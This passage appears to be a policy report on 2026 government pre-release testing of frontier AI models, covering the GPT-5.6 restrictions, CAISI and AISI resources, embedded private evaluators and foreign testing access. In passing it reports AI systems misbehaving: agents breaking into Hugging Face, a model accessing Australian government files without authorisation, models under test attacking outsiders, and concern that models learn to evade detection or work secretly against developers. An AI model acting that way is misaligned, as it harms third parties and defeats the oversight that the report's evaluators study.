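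OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Two White House offices made the request, one led by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

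Around 20 companies received the preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company told the government which partners were taking part. Altman described tighter control in a memo to employees, saying the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had not reached OpenAI's critical level of cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some components of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. It also said that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the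 best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

CAISI tested the model further during the preview, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". Officials hadn't yet finished their standards for releasing such models, so it is unclear what test result would have kept GPT-5.6 restricted.

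### The framework and the lawsuit

OpenAI hoped that the framework under Executive Order 14409 would replace these negotiations with a repeatable process. The administration said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, and on 4 August it showed the text to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Protect Democracy's complaint quotes an official who accepted that the framework was unclassified but saw no need to "broadcast" it.

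Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text on 7 August under the federal Freedom of Information Act. It didn't ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. On 1 September it sued four agencies. It argued that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the records would lose much of their value if they came out at the usual pace of a lawsuit.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list.

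| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security, the same cyber law, confidential business information |

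Earlier events raise doubts about the grounds for withholding the framework. The national-security exemption covers only properly classified records, but an official called the framework unclassified in August. Officials may have classified some or all of it later. The exemption for deliberations mainly protects communications inside the government, but officials had already shown the framework to companies. A judge may have to settle these points. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

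The list also supports Altman's account of the GPT-5.6 preview. In the 28 messages, officials told developers which partners they had cleared for early access to a covered model, and the government says the names came from confidential customer lists. The first message dates from the day before the preview and the last from ten weeks after GPT-5.6's general release, so officials apparently kept clearing partners after the summer's negotiations had ended.

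Congress may get the framework sooner than the courts can force its release. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that Democrats were still pushing for answers. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas, but the White House could resist by claiming executive privilege.

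The administration has set deadlines for companies to strengthen their own controls. On 3 December officials met six signatories of the autumn AI accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The White House's published milestones don't cover what the government would do if an auditor or evaluator found a dangerous model.

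### Whether this is licensing in practice

Under a licensing system, the law forbids a company from selling a product until an official permits it. Executive Order 14409 contains no such rule, but critics argue that government pressure has had the same effect. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the arrangement in June as de facto licensing with requirements that nobody knew, including the administration. The Center for American Progress and Londoño reached much the same conclusion but disagree about regulation. The Center wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear power to restrict models temporarily, while Londoño thinks heavy-handed approval before release is deeply flawed.

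Their argument depends mainly on the government's leverage over companies. When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, it knew that the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier. The department also has other controls, including a January 2025 rule that requires a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Officials stopped enforcing the rule that May but never removed it from the regulations, and National Law Review notes that they could revive it without notice. A company can decline a request from a department with these powers, but it takes a considerable risk by doing so.

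The lack of public criteria adds to the concern. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but exclude the Democratic National Committee. There is no public evidence of anything like this, but it would be hard to detect if the partners were kept secret.

Companies also have little chance of a quick appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the court review that federal agencies usually face, so Anthropic's realistic option in June was to negotiate. The company had more success under other laws in March, when a court temporarily blocked parts of the administration's earlier action against it. That action included an order for federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

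The administration responds that testing and meetings are voluntary and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. It defends the secrecy by saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security and reveal confidential customer lists. OpenAI partly supports the first point, since it described its own limited release as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation (Fortune, 2026).

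The administration's answer doesn't fit Anthropic's case. From 12 to 30 June, the company legally needed a licence before any foreigner could use its models, regardless of what the executive order said about licensing. In practice, this requirement kept Americans from using them too.

The GPT-5.6 case is less clear. OpenAI faced no public legal order, but it gave up a planned general launch at the government's request and let officials approve its early customers. In practice, OpenAI seems to have needed permission, at least for this model. Without the framework, it is hard to judge whether the same is true of covered models generally. Google also said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, but early access alone doesn't show that Google needed approval to release it.

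Anthropic let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so Londoño is wrong to cite the case as evidence that companies that don't submit to testing will likely face retaliation. He also writes that Anthropic claimed to have received assurances that the model was safe, but its statement mentions only the testing and its results.

Under the current arrangement, a developer can bear the costs of a review without gaining any assurance that it can keep its model on sale. Anthropic cooperated with testing and still lost its models three days after release. A licence, by contrast, normally protects its holder until officials formally withdraw it.

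Three days after Trump signed the order, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) wrote in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that it creates the framework for a workable system but fails to make that system mandatory. The events of June partly support this view. CAISI already worked with both companies, which probably helped it test Anthropic's repaired safeguards and GPT-5.6 within weeks. But mandatory testing would not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5, because there was no rule for what officials could do with a worrying result.

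Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a process, set by statute, that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company and its critics in Congress therefore disagree mostly about how hard it should be to block a release.

### Rules for restricting a release

If the government published a threshold, developers would know which findings lead to which response. The government might announce, for instance, that a universal jailbreak of a model's cyber safeguards will delay its general release until the developer fixes it, while a narrow jailbreak will lead only to private advice. Fable 5 would probably have stayed on sale under that rule. However, a new danger may not fit any category written in advance, so the government would also need an emergency power.

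Deadlines after which a release can go ahead, like the one in Gottheimer's bill, prevent endless reviews. If a 30-day deadline had run from the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI could have told customers to expect the model by 26 July unless the tests found a serious problem. The model came out before then, so the deadline would have given OpenAI more certainty but not an earlier release.

If an overloaded agency let a dangerous closed model through, officials could still order its withdrawal, but nobody can recall published weights. It would therefore make sense to allow the release of closed models by default and require explicit approval before a developer publishes the weights of a model above a high danger threshold.

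Written reasons would take little effort and would have helped in June. If the letter to Anthropic had named the technique, the evidence and the harm that officials feared, the company could have started on a repair or a rebuttal that evening. Written reasons also expose inconsistent treatment. If GPT-5.5 could do everything that Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, officials would have had to explain why they restricted only Fable 5. They could give classified details to company staff with security clearances and publish a summary for everyone else.

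An appeal is useful only if it is fast and independent. The June controls lasted 18 days, so an appeals body that took two months would have ruled after they ended. Senior Commerce Department officials could hear an appeal quickly, but they might be reluctant to overrule their own department. A small standing panel of technical experts with security clearances could be more independent, and it could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with other models within days.

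Court approval gives companies the strongest protection, but it can delay action in an emergency. Anthropic's draft bill would require it before the government could block a model, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act first. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary issue emergency orders, with fines of up to $20 million a day for companies that disobey, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The Center for American Progress would accept a temporary power for the executive, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

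A reasonable compromise would let officials suspend a model at once, but only for a short period unless a judge agreed to extend it. Without a judge's approval, the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have lapsed on 19 June under a seven-day limit, or on 26 June under a 14-day limit. Judges know little about jailbreaks and would depend heavily on the evaluators' evidence. In this case, the government might have had to explain why it wanted to extend a suspension when CAISI thought the safeguards were very strong.

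None of the protections against orders would have helped OpenAI much, because it agreed to a request and had no order to challenge. Stricter rules for orders blocking a release could make such requests more common, since officials whose orders go before a judge may prefer to ask the company informally. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring officials to put in writing every request to limit or delay a release, with their reasons, and report it to the relevant committees within a few days, even when the company agrees.

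## Staffing, funding and sharing the work of testing

A government needs people who can produce reliable evidence within weeks if it wants to give reasons for delaying a release or defend the delay in court. CAISI has few such people. AISI has more, but its planned budget is flat while the number of models grows. Both could test more by automating tests, borrowing experts from other agencies or relying on private evaluators, but each of these options makes some kinds of mistakes more likely.

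### What CAISI and AISI have to work with

CAISI's regular budget has been $10 million a year for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, because it also counts a $10 million loan to CAISI, spread over two years. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

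The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. But DSIT, the science department that housed it until this year, planned £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If inflation runs at 2 per cent, the last of those budgets will be worth about 6 per cent less than the first.

AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and the UK government promised in a policy paper to give it a dedicated share. This computing helps mostly with testing open-weight models, because developers usually run closed ones on their own servers.

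Skilled people are probably harder to get than computers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Most US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and AISI has advertised research posts at up to £145,000. Leading AI companies advertise research jobs at well over $300,000 plus shares. Kratsios wants CAISI to recruit people for "tours of duty". This might attract researchers who would accept lower pay for a year or two, but some of them would be testing models from companies they hoped to work for next.

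The two institutes' output is hard to compare. NIST had counted 40-odd evaluations by May 2026, about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024, but the count doesn't distinguish a quick check from a month's work. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This is some evidence that AISI's larger team finds more, but developers choose what goes into a system card, and CAISI may have had classified findings that nobody could publish.

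Congress may give CAISI more money. A bill to write the centre into law would provide $20 million a year, which Transformer says is the most that House spending rules currently allow. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre would need.

### CAISI's directors and the White House

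CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

The centre has also become less open. In May, the Commerce Department removed details of the new Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements from its website without explanation. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its model assessments.

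In October, shortly before news broke of CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

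On a favourable reading, the move would finally get CAISI's findings to the people who make the decisions. A White House official attributed it to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Events in June give this reading some support. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the company to withdraw it, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The president's advisers and cabinet members were arguing among themselves, and CAISI was mostly uninvolved.

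Burns's removal makes it harder to dismiss critics' fear that the White House will mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI result, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice because CAISI has stopped publishing.

AISI is close to political power too. It sits in the Cabinet Office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its most useful difference from CAISI is that it still publishes results, including unflattering ones about its own conduct. If CAISI resumed publishing on a fixed schedule and removed only classified details, its reporting line would be much less worrying.

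### How many evaluators it takes

Suppose ten developers each release six models or significant updates a year, and evaluators test each release for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. If testing for each risk takes 15 evaluator-days, the work comes to 10 × 6 × 4 × 15 = 3,600 evaluator-days a year. That would take about 16 evaluators, each working 220 days a year.

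The government could instead fully test the 15 most important releases and run two days of automated tests per risk on the other 45. The table is based on an assumed cost of $2,000 per evaluator-day for pay and overheads, and excludes computing costs.

| Plan | Evaluator-days a year | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests for all 60 releases | 3,600 | 16.4 | $7.2 million |
| 15 full tests, 45 light ones | 1,260 | 5.7 | $2.5 million |
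| 15 full tests, 5 more chosen at random, 40 light ones | 1,520 | 6.9 | $3.0 million |

Testing everything would take nearly three-quarters of CAISI's regular budget, leaving just over a quarter for all its other work, including writing new tests, assessing foreign models after release and doing research. The lighter plan looks easily affordable.

But these are annual averages, and developers don't space their releases evenly. A full test takes 60 evaluator-days, so finishing one in five working days takes 12 evaluators. If three developers launched in the same week, the government would need 36. With 20 working days for each test, it could do all three with nine. A longer testing window therefore reduces the number of evaluators needed when releases cluster, and it also improves the tests.

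Two days of light testing is long enough to run existing tests but not to investigate a strange result. Evaluators would be most likely to miss abilities that appear only in long tasks, and dangers that nobody has written a test for. They might also have trusted a developer who wrongly described an update as minor. Light testing could miss a change like the one AISI saw in Mythos Preview, when a newer checkpoint completed an industrial attack simulation that the earlier one had always failed.

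Suppose 5 per cent of the 45 lightly tested releases have a serious new danger, and a light test catches half of these. The government would then miss about one dangerous release a year (45 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1). Choosing five of the 45 at random for full tests would require little more than one extra person. Each release would have only a one-in-nine chance of selection, so most of the misses would remain. But over several years officials would learn how often the light tests fail, and developers couldn't count on a "minor update" label to avoid scrutiny.

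### Automating the work

Shared software saves evaluators from rebuilding the same tools. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations. Another institute can take a test written for Inspect and run it on a different model, which mostly requires computing time. Governments still need some private tests that developers can't train on.

Running a test is also easier to automate than checking how the model got its result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way.

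AI models can read those steps far faster than people, but so far they aren't very reliable. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

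People can still use such agents if they check the agents' work. For example, an AI reader might flag 50 of 1,000 transcripts as suspicious. Instead of reading all 1,000, evaluators could read those 50, plus 100 chosen at random from the other 950. If the AI reader had missed 20 bad transcripts, the random sample would have about an 89 per cent chance of including at least one, and evaluators who found it would know not to trust the rest of the AI reader's work. If the AI reader had missed only one, evaluators would probably miss it too.

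### Borrowing experts from other agencies

CAISI can't keep a full-time specialist for every subject a test might involve. An expert in nerve agent production might be essential for a few days and have nothing to do for CAISI the rest of the year. The TRAINS Taskforce, the group of government experts that CAISI convenes, is meant to help with this. When officials set it up in 2024, its members included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health.

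Borrowing experts from other agencies is a cheap way to get rare knowledge, some of it classified. However, these experts still answer to their own agencies, which may need them the week a model arrives. An expert who joins for three days also has little time to learn how to get good answers out of a model. TRAINS therefore seems better suited to writing questions in advance and judging answers than to running the tests.

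The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, which could add to this pool. Several of them, including MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already work on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies behind Executive Order 14409. The centres would act much like the assessors in FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services. The Federation accepts that using them would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because they already have the necessary buildings and technical staff.

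Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to another department. Transformer reports that they considered the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and national-security expertise. The Commerce Department, where CAISI is now, exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding faults in the products of the country's most valuable companies. But a move would disrupt a small team that has already lost two directors in a year, and the new department would have interests of its own.

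### The White House Accord

The largest new supply of testing may come from private evaluators. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use
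- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. According to the accord's text, Congress might eventually turn the measures into law. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor compliance.

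Auditors under the accord also do a different job from CAISI. They check whether a company's controls work, which need not involve measuring how much a model could help someone build a weapon. A company could have a diligent auditor and still release a model whose dangerous abilities no outsider had tested.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. Embedded assessors work inside the company, where they can see training records and talk to staff.

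| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
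| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December, with a longer follow-up intended for 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

This work fills a gap in ordinary testing before release. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that if later models appeared to misbehave less, they might just have learned to evade detection. To find out, evaluators need to see how a model's behaviour changed in training and what it did inside the company, which they can't learn by questioning the finished model for a few days.

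The dispute is over how independent the assessors are. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to that. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on its requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to cut confidential details from its report. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

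Outside testers have some protections. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, only computing, equipment and office space, and it keeps editorial control. It will report which requests OpenAI refused, and the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the uncut report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work is essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

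Access to employees is more restricted. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved, and it can't publish what they say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

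Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say the company is retreating from Altman's promise. The published terms support their main point, though the researchers have a grievance against their former employer. Mother Jones also criticised the terms, but its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work as a useful start but adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

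Anthropic has given METR much more access than OpenAI's terms allowed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and details of model design. A leading developer can evidently operate with looser terms than OpenAI's, so OpenAI's terms were a choice. No law requires Anthropic to give this access, so it could still withdraw it.

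### Accrediting private auditors

Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, argues that the federal government can't check every model and shouldn't try. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, she proposes that the government accredit private organisations to work inside AI companies and call in federal or state enforcers when a company falls short. Illinois already requires safety audits, and a California law signed in October creates a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

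Accreditation could set minimum standards for skill, security and independence, which would help small developers that can't judge evaluators themselves. Security needs particular attention because every evaluator with access to an unreleased model is another target for thieves. This year METR disclosed two incidents, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

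A regulator can't accredit auditors against standards that don't exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which includes third-party audits. It says the proposal presents a sequence of steps as a list of obligations, without stating what each step depends on. For auditing, somebody would first need to define what auditors check and what counts as passing.

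There may also be too few auditors for a regulator to enforce accreditation strictly. If ten developers had only three auditors between them, suspending one would leave a third of the market without an auditor, and the regulator might overlook poor work to avoid this. However, one evaluator can serve several competing companies and apply the same method to each. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, all within a single month.

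### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation shows why governments delegate safety checks and how delegation can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could never hire enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets approved manufacturers use their own employees to confirm, on its behalf, that a design meets safety rules. This kind of delegation has a long history, and no passenger died in an accident on a US airline between February 2009 and April 2018.

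The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. The plane included software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

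The Boeing employees who did the FAA's checking worked for the company seeking approval for the aircraft. In a 2016 internal survey that a House committee later made public, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Private AI evaluators are more independent because the developer doesn't employ them. But they may soften a report if they need the developer's permission to test again next year, and OpenAI's power to approve individual assessors gives it some influence over who does the checking.

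FAA officials also misjudged how much training pilots needed, a decision they had not delegated. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived those officials about MCAS. A government can therefore make a decision itself and still depend entirely on what the company tells it. This is a reason to give AI evaluators direct access to training records and staff, and to require developers to report late changes to a model.

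Congress tightened the system in December 2020, partly by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. These reforms depend on a regulator with detailed standards and the power to ground an aircraft. The United States has neither settled standards for AI testing nor a comparable legal power over AI, so private AI evaluators would have less regulatory backing than the FAA's delegates did.

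### Who should pay and who should choose

More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September setting out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they want evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings.

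Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose as an evaluator that month, would have trouble meeting the second condition. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Anthropic's models, so an honest but damaging report could hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic is also paying for Accenture's evaluation work for now, although it says that pooled or government money should eventually replace its funding.

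Testers funded by donations don't need to charge fees, but their independence can still be doubted. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, yet David Sacks and other critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donors can also lose interest, although METR recently raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, seven times CAISI's regular annual budget.

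Industry could easily afford to pay into a common fund. In the example above, full tests of all 60 releases cost $7.2 million, or $720,000 for each of the ten developers, not including computing. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Together, that averages at least $400 million a year, 40 times CAISI's regular budget. Even a small part of this could pay for a lot of testing if it went to a fund that developers didn't control.

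Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays. A developer that can pick from an accredited list will tend to avoid evaluators known for asking awkward questions, even if every fee is fixed in advance. CAISI or an independent body could instead assign evaluators and rotate them every few years. Developers could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or poor security, but not over its past findings. New evaluators would need time to learn each company's systems, so replacing part of a team at a time would make sense.

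### What the government still has to do

Logan Koepke of the civil-rights non-profit Upturn asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing plays if companies are hiring their own evaluators. One role is classified work, for which most private evaluators lack clearance. Officials also have to decide which models need testing and whether to restrict a release. A private body shouldn't have the final say on either decision, because voters can't hold it to account.

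The government must also check the accredited evaluators' work. If they did all 1,260 days of testing in the lighter plan, officials could repeat a tenth of it and add ten days of classified tests for each of the 15 major releases in 276 days, little more than one person's working year. But no single person is expert in hacking, biology, chemistry and the behaviour of AI agents, and several models may arrive at once. The smallest useful government team therefore depends on the range of skills it needs, and is much larger than the number of working days alone would require. The team would also need enough experience of running full tests to recognise when a private evaluator's report was wrong.

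## When several governments want access to the same model

Most frontier developers are American, but their models can cause harm anywhere. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, as Business Standard reported. Australia has an AI institute but, unlike the EU, no statute that lets it demand access to OpenAI's models.

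Giving every worried government access would burden the developer and increase the risk of a leak. If three governments tested a model one after another and each took 20 working days, the developer would wait 12 weeks. Testing at the same time avoids the wait, but the developer then has to support three teams at once. The weights or a helpful-only version could also leak from any team that has them. If each evaluator had a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak, the chance of at least one would be about 3 per cent with three evaluators and nearly 10 per cent with ten.

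### The 2026 dispute over AISI's access

Until September 2026, AISI had better access to American models than any other foreign evaluator. In April it was the only organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos Preview, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

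Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing, and British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American developers. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Because Mythos 5.1 wasn't on general release, AISI couldn't test it as an ordinary customer either. At about the same time, however, AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

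On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

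The official may have been describing the usual order of testing, since the US government had also tested Fable 5 before its launch. If so, the change in September was that AISI had to wait until after the launch. The official's reason makes some sense, because a strong hacking model in foreign hands is a risk to unpatched American networks. AISI's July incident, in which models under test attacked outsiders, would have been a more specific reason for caution, but the official didn't cite it.

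The British government replied that the risks cross borders and no country can tackle them alone. It also played down the damage. De Zoete wrote that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Ministers can probably judge from such a sample how fast AI is advancing, but it won't reveal a weak safeguard in a model that AISI didn't receive.

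On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the change followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

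Narayan announced the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This supports the Telegraph's report, but not very strongly, because the White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that Narayan didn't name all the models. He also acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

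The White House can make the same request again at any time. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already argued in July, after the export controls on Anthropic's models ended, that such reversals undercut global safety. Good relations in other areas don't seem to prevent these reversals. Two days before Politico's story, Burnham was due to announce a partnership with the US War Department on military AI, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*.

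### Britain's plans for the G20

Burnham wants a more durable arrangement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in December 2026, and he hopes G20 leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. One of the compact's four proposed principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and that Burnham is offering AISI's expertise to other countries.

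These plans don't yet give any government the right to test an unreleased model. Burnham will also have trouble winning over Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). British officials are considering something like a "coalition of the willing" and will probably begin with private talks, according to Politico reporting summarised in Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

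Every G20 member has also endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text that advises against creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the principles call for governments and industry to work more closely together to vet new technologies. A compact that relied on existing institutes could therefore fit the principles, at least as written.

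### Four ways to divide the testing

Suppose three governments want to test a model, and a full test takes 20 working days.

| Design | Working days until all have finished | Security | Independence | States with no evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
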